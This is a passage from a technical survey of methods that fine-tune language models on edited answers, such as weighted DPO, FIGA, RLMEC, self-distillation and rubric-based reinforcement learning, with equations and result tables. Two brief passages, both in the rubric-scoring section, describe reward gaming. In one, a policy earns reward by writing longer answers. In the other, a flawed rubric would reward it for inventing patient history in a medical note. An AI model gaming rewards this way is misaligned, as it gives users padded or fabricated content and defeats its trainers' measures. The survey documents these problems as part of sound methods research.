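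Dividing by N also matters, because ordinary DPO sums log-probabilities instead of averaging them. Suppose training raises three edited tokens in a 100-token answer from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5. The sum grows by 18.6 nats and the weighted average by 0.83. With the β of 0.5 that Yu and colleagues used, the pair's weight in training falls from 0.5 to about 0.0001 under the sum and to 0.40 under the average. Averaging therefore lets a pair influence training for much longer, which could help even without extra emphasis on the changed words.

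The table shows the percentage of answers, across 146 test items, that people judged to contain each kind of hallucination. Before preference training, the full method also fine-tunes Muffin on VQAv2, a set of short visual questions with human-written answers.

| Training | Any | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
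| VQAv2, then plain DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| VQAv2, then weighted DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The full method reduced the number of answers with a hallucination by 28. VQAv2 accounts for 14 of these, plain DPO on the corrections for 11, and the weighting for only 3. The paper's headline 34.8% reduction in hallucination is the relative fall in object errors, from 33.6% to 21.9%. Plain DPO achieved the same fall. Weighting reduced position errors by six answers and increased number errors by four. With so few test items, these differences could be chance.

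The evidence for the corrections themselves is stronger. A model trained on 200 corrected answers hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 ranked pairs from the LLaVA-RLHF project. But that project collected its pairs for a different model, which may partly explain why more of them were needed.

Yoon, Song and Park (2025), in *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination*, use the kind of DPO loss described earlier that compares only the corrected span with the original one. If the model misreads a clock, for example, the loss compares the right time with the wrong one. They justify leaving out the unchanged text by assuming that it doesn't affect the reward. They also add a term that teaches the model to rely on the relevant part of the image.

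With both changes, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell from 66.8% to 20.1%, and its scores on four general tests rose. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the share fell from 48.2% to 31.4%, but its scores on all four tests also fell. So restricting the loss to the error does not guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same.

### Rewarding new words and penalizing old ones

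FIGA, a method that Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, describe, rewards the words an editor added and penalizes the words the editor removed:

L(FIGA) = −a Σ(new) log π + b Σ(removed) log π − u Σ(kept) log π

The sums over new and kept tokens use the revised answer, and the sum over removed tokens uses the draft. A replacement counts as one removed token and one new one. Guo and colleagues set a to 1, b to 0.5 and u to 0, so the kept tokens have no direct effect.

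They applied FIGA to Alpaca-7B. They kept prompts for which a reward model gave Alpaca's answer a low score and an existing reference answer a high one. ChatGPT then used the reference to improve Alpaca's answer with as few changes as possible, which gave 17,333 examples. The revisions scored well below the references on the reward model, averaging 1.78 compared with 3.94. Even so, FIGA did better with the revisions, averaging 34.9 over seven measures compared with 31.1 with the references. Turning Alpaca's answer into the revision took about half as many edits as turning it into the reference, so the revisions were probably easier for the policy to learn.

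DPO's update shrinks as the margin grows, but this loss falls without limit as the removed words become less likely. Guo and colleagues therefore penalize a removed token only if its negative log-likelihood is below 0.6, meaning the policy gives it a probability above about 0.55. The table shows why the penalty needs this limit.

| Training | Average of seven measures | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
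| None | 31.7 | 39.2 | 33.7 |
| SFT | 31.1 | 39.3 | 22.0 |
| FIGA | 34.9 | 40.8 | 42.0 |
| FIGA without the penalty | 34.2 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| FIGA, penalizing every removed token | 28.1 | 28.1 | 24.0 |
| FIGA, with u = 0.3 | 33.0 | 41.2 | 32.2 |

When the penalty covered every removed token, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. This fits Ren and Sutherland's warning about lowering the probability of tokens that are already unlikely. With the threshold, the penalty raised the average score by 0.7 points, all of it from TruthfulQA. That test also accounts for about three quarters of FIGA's lead over SFT, so the evidence for a general improvement is weak.

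A later paper from the same university tested FIGA on question answering and found that it lowered the average score from 58.9 to 54.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 64.7 to 55.2 for a 13-billion-parameter one.

### Learning token rewards from minimal edits

Weights taken from an edit apply only to the answer that somebody edited. For reinforcement learning, which keeps sampling new answers, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, train a reward model to score every token. Claude 2 minimally edited the less preferred response in each pair of an existing dataset, and the edited version became the preferred one. The reward for a whole response is the average of its token rewards:

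R(y) = (1/T) Σₜ rₜ

Xu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model to compare the two versions. If they have the same length and the unchanged tokens get the same rewards in both, those rewards cancel. The loss becomes

L = −log σ( (1/T) Σ(changed) [r⁺ₜ − r⁻ₜ] )

The reward model then learns to score 1889 above 1899. The unchanged words have no effect if they get the same rewards in both versions, but the rewards for those after the edit can differ because the reward model reads different text before them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rigorously prove this way of allocating rewards works.

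They used the rewards to train LLaMA-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had Claude compare its answers with those of an OpenAI model. Ordinary preference data gave a win rate of 46.5%. The edited pairs gave 51.2% with a single reward per response and 51.6% with token rewards (both ±1.8 points), so nearly all of the gain came with the edited data. Some of the gain may be due to how the test was done, since Claude models both wrote the edits and judged the results, and the figure for ordinary preference data came from an earlier paper. With token rewards, PPO reached its best performance in two hours instead of four.

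In RLMEC, the reward model is itself an editor. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, had Claude 2 find the first wrong step in flawed solutions and rewrite them with few changes. They then trained a smaller model on these examples. Given a question, a reference solution and the policy's attempt, this model tends to copy correct tokens and replace wrong ones. Its probability q of copying a token therefore serves as a score:

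Rₜ = clip(q − 0.5, low, high)

Each word's score is limited to between −0.1 and 0 in a wrong solution, and between 0 and 0.5 in a correct one. If the editor model would copy 1899 from a wrong solution with probability 0.02, the limit raises its score from −0.48 to −0.1. A correct word in the same solution, with a copying probability of 0.98, would have its score lowered from 0.48 to 0. In a correct solution, that word would keep its score of 0.48.

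RLMEC also trains the policy to imitate the rewritten solution, with extra weight on the changed tokens. The table shows accuracy for 13-billion-parameter models on two question-answering tests (ECQA and ARC) and two mathematics tests.

| Training | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1 | 62.5 | 56.6 | 41.3 |
| Imitation only | 77.9 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 43.8 |
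| Imitation and reinforcement learning, no token-level signal | 78.8 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 44.5 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| Token rewards without imitation | 74.3 | 61.3 | 7.4 | 20.1 |

Imitation alone accounts for about 2.0 of the 2.9 points that the full method gains on average, and the token-level signal accounts for about 0.4. Without imitation, performance in mathematics collapsed. Chen and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible solutions for the policy to find good ones from token rewards alone. The policy also can't learn from a penalty on 1899 which year to write instead.

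Three of these experiments (RLHF-V, token rewards from Claude 2's edits, and RLMEC) separate the effect of training on corrected answers from the effect of directing credit to the changed words. In all three, training on corrected answers helped more, so a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on better corrections first.

### Segment rewards without edits

Rewards can also target parts of a response when no edited version exists. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark errors in long answers. Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained a factual error. The reward model for facts therefore scores whole sentences. Edits could have the same problem, since the exact words changed may depend on the editor as much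 as on the error.

In a simpler experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues gave each sentence a reward equal to how much it lowered the text's toxicity score. GPT-2 trained this way had a toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 when it received one reward for the whole text.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, assign credit within a response without any marks on the text. They start a new segment wherever the next token is hard to predict (entropy above 1.75). A reward model scores each segment, and it is trained so that the average scores match ordinary judgments of which whole response is better. Over some 700,000 comparisons, the model can learn which kinds of segments tend to appear in preferred answers. With an edited pair, a single comparison is enough to narrow down which words made the difference.

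The table gives win rates for Phi-3 Mini after PPO with rewards for units of different sizes. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 |

Smaller units did not always help. Yin and colleagues argue that a single token often means too little to deserve a score, since it may be only part of a word. The segment method also depended on rescaling rewards by their position in the response. Without rescaling, it scored 19.6 on AlpacaEval 2, well below the method that gives a single reward for the whole response.

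Another approach, PRIME, bases token rewards on whether final answers are correct. It trains a second language model on these outcomes and scores each token by β log(π/π₀), where π is the second model and π₀ is a fixed reference (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026). This is the quantity that DPO treats as a reward, applied to one token at a time.

### Correcting one step of a reasoning trace

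A failed solution to a hard mathematics problem can contain thousands of correct tokens before its first mistake. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer penalizes all of them equally. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gets no training signal from it, because all the attempts have the same score.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, have the model correct a single step, which they call an intervention. Their method, Intervention Training, starts from failed attempts by Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

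1. The model compares its attempt with a reference solution and finds the first wrong step.
2. It writes a replacement for that step, typically under 200 tokens long. Full attempts average nearly 7,000.
3. It continues from the replacement without the reference solution. The replacement is kept if at least one of 32 continuations reaches the right answer.

Replacements that contain the final answer are discarded, so that the model can't simply memorize it.

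Yang and colleagues tested the replacement steps on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model solved 29 of the problems at least once when it continued from its original wrong step, and 80 when it continued from a replacement written with a reference solution. When it wrote the replacements without a reference solution, it solved 47. Even with the reference solution, only 1.56% of continuations succeeded on average.

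SFT then trains the policy on the steps before the mistake and on the replacement. If step k is the first wrong one and ỹₖ replaces it, the loss is

L(InT) = −Σ(t < k) log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(ỹₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

The paper's formula sums up to k, which would include the wrong step, but its algorithm leaves that step out. The loss has no explicit penalty for the mistake. It makes the mistake less likely only by making the replacement more likely at the same point.

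Yang and colleagues compared several choices of what to train on, using 235 problems.

| Text in the loss | Problems solved at least once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps and replacement | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, without checking that replacements can succeed | 196 | 5.06% |
| Replacement only | 162 | 2.87% |
| Earlier steps, replacement and successful continuation | 111 | 2.31% |

The replacement only makes sense after the earlier steps, so if training doesn't reinforce those steps, the policy may start differently and make a mistake that the replacement doesn't address. In FIGA, however, giving weight to unchanged tokens lowered scores. This may be because most sentences in a chat answer depend less on what comes before them than a step in a proof does.

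It is more surprising that adding a correct continuation did so much harm. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the policy trying a narrower range of solutions after learning to copy one continuation. The continuation may also dilute the training signal from the replacement, because it can be several thousand tokens long while the replacement is fewer than 200.

After SFT, the policy goes through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table compares the result with those from other uses of the same kind of reference solution. The last column is the mean over four competition tests, two of which allow eight attempts per problem.

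| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Mean of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| SFT on reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| SFT on complete rewrites, then reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| Intervention Training, then reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.9 |

The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench is relative to the untrained model, and reinforcement learning alone achieved about 12 of those points. Over the four tests, the interventions added 3.0 points. The comparison with complete rewrites is more informative because the same model wrote both kinds of correction with the help of reference solutions. Correcting one step led to a score 6.2 points higher than rewriting everything. The one-step corrections were also more likely under the original model, as expected, since it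 had written most of the text.

### Where an edit and its cause come apart

An edit shows where the text changed, which may not be where the answer went wrong. In Sample A, three of the four replaced words only repair the false claim that followed from the wrong year. FIGA would reward each word of "ready in time" as strongly as 1889. The same problem occurs in an example from Xu and colleagues, where a response lists iron instead of aluminium among the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, then describes iron's importance. The edit changes one word in the list but most of the later sentence, so most of the changed words are in the sentence that followed from the error.

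Some changes only keep the grammar correct. If an editor corrects "one level" to "three levels" in "the tower has one level open to visitors", the plural ending also counts as a change, although only the number was wrong.

A fault can also begin before the first change. Suppose a draft says, "It was built for the 1900 World's Fair and finished in 1899", and the editor changes only 1899 to 1889. All the extra weight falls on 1889, but the mistake probably began with the wrong fair. Intervention Training gives some evidence that this happens in long reasoning. Restarting just before the step marked as wrong solved 31 of 334 problems, while starting from scratch solved 40. If the marked step had been the main cause of failure, keeping the correct steps before it should have helped. Some attempts had probably taken an unpromising approach before that step, even though each earlier step was valid.

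A more direct test of cause is to measure how each step changes the chance of success. Let V(s) be the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer when it continues from the text s. The credit for a step is then

ΔV = V(text including the step) − V(text before the step)

A developer can estimate V by sampling several continuations and counting how many are correct. Suppose 30% of continuations from "The Eiffel Tower was finished in" are fully correct, but only 1% are correct after the policy writes 1899. The year then gets a credit of −0.29. The sentence about the delay can lower the chance of success by at most another 0.01, so the year gets nearly all the negative credit.

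Several 2026 methods use this idea in reinforcement learning on the policy's own fresh samples. *SAEPO* (2026) defines a token's contribution in the same way and checks its scores with controlled edits and sampled continuations. *ForkGRPO* (2026) applies the measure to segments in diffusion language models, which can generate text out of left-to-right order. About 1% to 5% of segments in successful answers lowered the chance of success, although a single reward for the whole answer would have reinforced them. The opposite mistake, penalizing a helpful segment because the answer failed, was more common.

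Sampling continuations at every step takes a lot of compute. With 32 continuations at each of 50 steps, a single answer requires 1,600. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead estimates how much each token influences the final answer, by either altering the text or using gradients, and shifts credit towards the influential tokens. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model divides its reasoning into separate thoughts, locates a faulty one and samples again from there. VPPO, described in *Know When to Stop* (2026), uses a separate reward model to find the first wrong step, then rewards everything before it and penalizes everything after it. This takes little compute, but it penalizes the consequences of a mistake as if they were further mistakes.

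Training on edits also gives little or no explicit credit to correct words left unchanged. These words mostly cancel in DPO, and they have zero weight in FIGA and in RLMEC's rewards for wrong solutions. A policy that learns only what to avoid may end up saying very little. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to describe images. Penalizing whole responses for hallucination reduced the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image to 4%, but the descriptions also covered far fewer of the objects that were there.

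The SCAPO method scores each part of a sentence separately. A part that mentions any object absent from the image gets a penalty. Otherwise, it earns a reward for each correct object it mentions for the first time and a smaller one for repetitions. A part that mentions no objects gets a small penalty, to discourage vague remarks. The share of absent objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, while coverage of the objects in the images rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. Scoring individual objects instead was unstable, and hallucination increased.

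SCAPO can give credit to correct statements because Long and colleagues had 5,000 images labelled for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object. Edited text rarely comes with labels like these. When an editor leaves "330 metres" alone, the developer can't tell whether the editor checked the height. Editors could supply much of the missing information by marking which change fixed the original error and which unchanged claims they verified.

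## Rewriting the target in the model's own words or using it only as a guide

Putting extra weight on the changed words still trains the policy to use the editor's wording, though often the developer only needs it to learn what those words convey. In the corrected Eiffel Tower answer, that is mainly the year 1889, which many sentences could state. Several methods try to teach a target's content while leaving some or all of the wording to the policy. Most tests of these methods used ordinary dataset answers as targets, but the methods don't depend on where a target came from.

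### Choosing the answer that fits the policy

The simplest method, GRAPE, selects among several good answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. It has three steps:

1. The developer collects answers to each prompt from existing datasets or from several models.
2. The policy computes the probability of each answer, which takes one pass through the text and no training.
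3. SFT trains the policy on the most likely answer.

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues used about 80,000 prompts in programming, mathematics and logic, and removed answers that failed a correctness check. The table shows average scores on programming and mathematics tests after SFT.

| Model | Answers from Llama 3.1 405B | Three times as many random answers | Most likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|
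| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

The pool included answers from Qwen2.5 72B, which may have been especially easy for the small Qwen model to predict, so part of its large gain could come from training on answers from a model in the same family. But selection also helped when all the answers came from one model. Mistral 7B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.1% when it trained on the most likely of ten answers from Qwen2.5 72B, compared with 25.8% when it trained on an existing dataset of Qwen2.5 72B's answers.

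GRAPE doesn't require the policy to write anything. However, likelihood doesn't measure truth. If the pool contains answers with both dates and the policy assigns a higher probability to 1899, GRAPE selects the wrong one, so the correctness check has to come first. Even among correct answers, GRAPE tends to pass over those the policy could learn the most from, because an answer with an unfamiliar detail is often less likely under the policy than one that leaves the detail out.

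Zhang and colleagues also warn against taking the idea to its limit. They fine-tuned a model, sampled solutions from it, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those solutions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 when trained this way, compared with 36.8 when trained on the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions.

### Restating the target

If no available answer fits, the policy can write one. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the policy each prompt and its target, and told it to write its own response using the target as a guide. For mathematics, software compared the two final answers and kept the original target if they differed. They then used SFT to train the policy on the restated answers.

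The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat after training on school mathematics. The last column is the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely when the prompt included text designed to defeat its safety training.

| Training | School mathematics | Programming | General win rate | Safe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 13.4 | 66.0 | 88.9 |
| Original solutions | 31.9 | 12.2 | 23.4 | 54.8 |
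| Restated solutions | 34.4 | 14.6 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

The original solutions are terse, so SFT on them probably taught the model to answer everything tersely, which would explain why its general win rate collapsed. Restating the solutions prevented that collapse but prevented only part of the loss of safety. The effects were smaller for the newer Llama 3 8B Instruct. After training on tool use, its score on school mathematics fell from 81.6 to 77.8 with the original targets and to 79.5 with restated ones.

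A paraphrase can bring back the error that the editor removed. A policy that strongly associates the Eiffel Tower with 1899 might write 1899 again, even with the corrected answer in its prompt, or leave out the date. Comparing only final answers would miss a caveat or explanation that the paraphrase dropped. If training falls back on the original text when a paraphrase fails, the policy still copies someone else's wording on the examples it finds hardest to restate. With an edited target, software could check that the paraphrase keeps each correction and request another attempt if it doesn't.

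Restated text is also not quite what the policy would write by itself, because the policy had the target in its context. For instance, Gemma's rewrites of Qwen's answers were still clearly less likely under Gemma than its own samples.

### Learning from a copy that has the answer

On-policy self-distillation closes that gap by training the policy on answers it wrote without the target. A second copy of the model, called the hinted copy here, has the target in its prompt. Each training step works as follows:

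1. The policy answers the prompt.
2. The hinted copy processes the prompt, the target and the policy's answer. It generates no solution of its own, as *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out, but it gives a probability for every possible next token at each position in the policy's answer.
3. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the hinted copy's.

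If c is the target, π′ the hinted copy and y the policy's own answer, the loss is

L = Σₜ D( π′(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where D is a measure of distance such as the KL divergence.

Suppose the policy gives 1899 a probability of 0.7 and 1889 a probability of 0.1, while the hinted copy gives them 0.05 and 0.9. Even if the policy writes 1899, training makes 1889 more likely at that point, because it compares the policy with the hinted copy on every possible token. Ordinary reinforcement learning could only penalize the year the policy wrote.

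Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, connect this method to the KL-penalized objective behind DPO, whose solution links the reward to the best policy. They assume that the hinted copy approximates that policy, so the reward for a token, up to scaling, is

rₜ = log π′(yₜ | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In the example, this is −2.6 for 1899 and +2.2 for 1889. The assumption requires the hinted copy to be good at the task and close to the policy. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct met both conditions on a tool-use test. It solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and 100% with one. The hinted copy was 0.68 nats from the original model, while the model trained with SFT on the demonstrations was 1.26 nats from it.

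Shenfeld and colleagues then taught the same model about natural disasters from 2025. After on-policy training, it answered 89% of questions without any error, compared with 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after SFT. They also tried SFT on answers written by the hinted copy, which is close to restating the target. On tool use, this worked better than ordinary SFT but less well than training on the policy's own answers. The on-policy method took about four times as long as SFT.

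The method also needs a model that can make good use of an example in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with SFT, while a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model seven points better.

The hint can be feedback on the policy's attempt rather than a complete answer. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the hinted copy receives feedback such as an error message from a failed program. In one example, Qwen3 8B wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was not to include n. The hinted copy's probabilities then differed from the policy's mainly around the mistake, so the comparison located the error without a corrected program. On competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for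 GRPO. An editor could write "the year is wrong" instead of correcting the year, though this would help only if the model could work out the right one.

### Whether self-distillation can teach new facts

In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) got much worse results when they used the on-policy method to teach models recent news. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 48.3% of the questions correctly after SFT but only 5.8% after on-policy self-distillation. Two smaller models showed a similar gap. They attribute this to the policy's answers being mostly wrong at first, so the hinted copy had to predict how mistaken text would continue. If the policy has already written the wrong date, such as 1899, even a copy that has the right date gives little useful guidance about the next sentence.

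This is hard to reconcile with the 89% on natural disasters. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on question-and-answer pairs totaling about five times the length of the source articles, so each fact probably came up several times. They also tuned the settings for each baseline, while Zhu and colleagues used the same settings for every method. Those settings may have suited the on-policy method badly, since that method also lowered Llama's score on tool use from 52.6% to 35.1%. So it is still unclear how reliably on-policy self-distillation teaches new facts.

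Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise called Gold-Conditioned Distillation. The policy and the hinted copy both process the target instead of the policy's answer, and the policy learns the hinted copy's probabilities at each position. If the target has "weight" but "mass" would also fit, the policy can keep some probability on "mass". Zhu and colleagues measured the average probability of the target's next token at positions where the hinted copy was unsure of it. This was 0.10 for the untrained model, 0.94 after SFT, and 0.86 after Gold-Conditioned Distillation.

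On recent news, Gold-Conditioned Distillation did slightly better than SFT for two models and slightly worse for Llama. Across four tasks in tool use and science, it scored 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than SFT on average. But the policy again trains only on text it didn't write, so it isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. Any error in the target also stays in the context, and the hinted copy will probably favour repeating it because it is prompted to reproduce the target.

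### Habits that only make sense with the hint

A policy can learn to act as if it had the hint. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes opened an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely fixed this.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), Kaur, Ri and colleagues report more serious damage to models that reason at length before answering. They trained five such models with full solutions as hints, and all five got worse at competition mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. For the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, they also used a larger model as the teacher, with and without the hint.

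| Teacher for Qwen3 1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, no hint | 39.2% |
| Qwen3 8B with the full solution | 35.0% |
| A copy of the policy with the full solution | 30.8% |

The same larger teacher helped when it wasn't given the solution but did harm when it was, so the hint was at least part of the cause. Kaur and colleagues point to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come just before a model reconsiders. A teacher that already has the solution rarely needs to reconsider, so it gives these words a low probability. The policy then learns to use them less, even though it still has to find the solution itself. The hinted copies could be brief because they had the answer. The trained models also became briefer, but without the same gains in accuracy.

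The loss appeared mainly when the models were allowed very long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better. Giving the teacher only the final answer also did less harm than giving it the full solution. A developer with an edited target might therefore try showing the teacher only the correction.

Reasoning models don't always get worse with on-policy self-distillation. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on medical questions, SFT lowered Olmo 3 7B Think's score from 31.2% to 23.5%, while on-policy self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. The model's answers became only about 9% shorter, and the medical questions may have required less trial and error than competition mathematics. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes another difficulty, which is that a hint about one problem may not help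 with the next. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) tests how much the hint contributes by comparing training with and without a reference solution.

### Scoring the policy's answers against the target

Reinforcement learning can use the target purely as a standard. The policy writes several answers, and each earns a reward for agreeing with the target. Software can check agreement in mathematics by comparing final answers, but free-form advice needs a judge to decide whether an answer agrees with the target.

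*Compute as Teacher* covers both cases without any human-written answers. For health questions, one training step works like this:

1. The policy answers the question eight times.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model fuses the eight answers into a reference answer.
3. The frozen copy turns the reference into a rubric of at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor.
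4. GPT-4o checks each of the policy's answers against each criterion. The reward is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets.
5. GRPO updates the policy with these rewards.

The paper also trained models to copy the fused references with SFT. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors. The standard errors are about 0.01.

| Model | Before training | Fused answers | Trained to copy | Trained by scoring |
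|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Copying gave Gemma a small gain and didn't help the other two models. Scoring helped all three and took Gemma and Llama well beyond the fused answers the starting models could produce. This is possible because the references can improve during training, as the policy gives the frozen copy better answers to fuse. Progress slows once the policy's answers mostly agree, since fusing them then adds little.

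The comparison favours scoring because GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged answers throughout the scoring runs but had no part in the copying runs, and it also graded the final test. Llama also made more than half of its total gain without the references, reaching 0.34 when the frozen copy wrote its criteria from the question alone.

Breaking the judgment into criteria was important. When the judge only decided whether an answer was equivalent to the reference, Llama's score fell to 0.18, well below its starting point. *Compute as Teacher* also had to penalize answers longer than 750 tokens to stop the policy from earning rewards just by writing more.

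A rubric passes on the reference's mistakes. If the fused answer gives the wrong year, 1899, a criterion may require that year, and an answer with the correct date then loses reward. In a similar example from the paper, a user supplies findings about a stroke patient and asks for a hospital admission note. The resulting rubric requires the note to report no chest pain and no recent falls, but the user mentioned neither. The policy would earn a higher reward for inventing medical history. A developer who starts from a checked correction could write the criteria from that instead.

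Scoring also discards most of the information in the target, including which words to change. If the policy never writes 1889, no answer gets the reward for the right date, so the correction has no effect. Self-distillation can raise the probability of a token that the policy never sampled, so in principle it is better suited to such cases.

Some methods don't use a judge. According to *Compute as Teacher*, VeriFree and RLPR reward the policy's reasoning by how probable it makes a reference answer. This makes most sense for short answers such as a year. The probability of a long answer depends heavily on its wording, so the original problem could return.

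### Starting from part of a good solution

Problems that the policy always fails give GRPO no training signal, but the developer can make them easier by supplying the first part of a good solution and having the policy finish it. The reward depends on the final answer, and the supplied opening serves only as context. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that the success rate rises almost steadily from nearly zero to nearly 100% as this opening gets longer.

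An opening of intermediate length is the most useful. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. If an opening raises the success rate to 50%, all eight attempts have the same result less than 1% of the time, so GRPO nearly always has both successes and failures to compare.

The policy may learn to finish solutions that it can't begin, but *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It trained models on hard problems with borrowed openings, and the gains carried over to new problems presented without openings. The method used computing power more efficiently than standard reinforcement learning, and it also worked with openings from a different model family.

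Those results concern mathematics, where practice on the later steps of a solution may also improve the earlier ones. A fact in the borrowed opening is different, because the policy never has to produce it. If the opening is "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889", the policy practises giving the height but not the date. The opening should therefore stop just before the correction, provided that the policy sometimes gets it right from there. The rest of the target then affects training only through whatever the reward checks.

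*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses the same idea for problems that the policy almost always solves, which give GRPO equally little to compare. It takes one of the policy's rare failed attempts and cuts it off at nine lengths, from 10% to 90% of the text. Training then starts from openings where the policy still succeeds about half the time, so the policy is trained to recover from its own mistakes. A developer who has collected drafts for editing already has such mistakes, including on problems where nobody has written a correction.

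## Direct comparisons of ways to train on the same edits

Most of the methods described so far came with their own data, which makes their results hard to compare. A few studies have trained one model in several ways on the same edits. Several found that imitation and preference training work better together than separately, but the ranking of the methods depends on the editor, the task and the measure of success.

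### Ranking answers or revising them

CH-Wang and colleagues compared two uses of an annotator's time. Four annotators read pairs of answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. They marked spans they liked or disliked, gave reasons, and said which answer was better. On average, they disliked 4.7 spans per answer and liked 0.5. The whole task took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for ranking alone. The difference was presumably small because ranking two long answers already requires close reading.

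Llama then revised 277 of the answers, fixing one disliked span at a time, which produced 1,303 rewrites. The researchers built several kinds of preference pair from this material and trained Llama on each. They rated the resulting models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
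|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two ranked answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Consecutive steps, a sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Consecutive steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

By these scores, the model trained on all the steps would beat the one trained on ranked answers about 73% of the time. The human evidence is limited, though, because the judges made only 263 comparisons among seven models, about a dozen for each pairing. The 95% confidence interval for the ranked-answer model is 4 to 247 points behind the best model. The 22-point difference between stepwise pairs and original-against-final pairs is not significant, so a developer could skip the intermediate versions without losing much.

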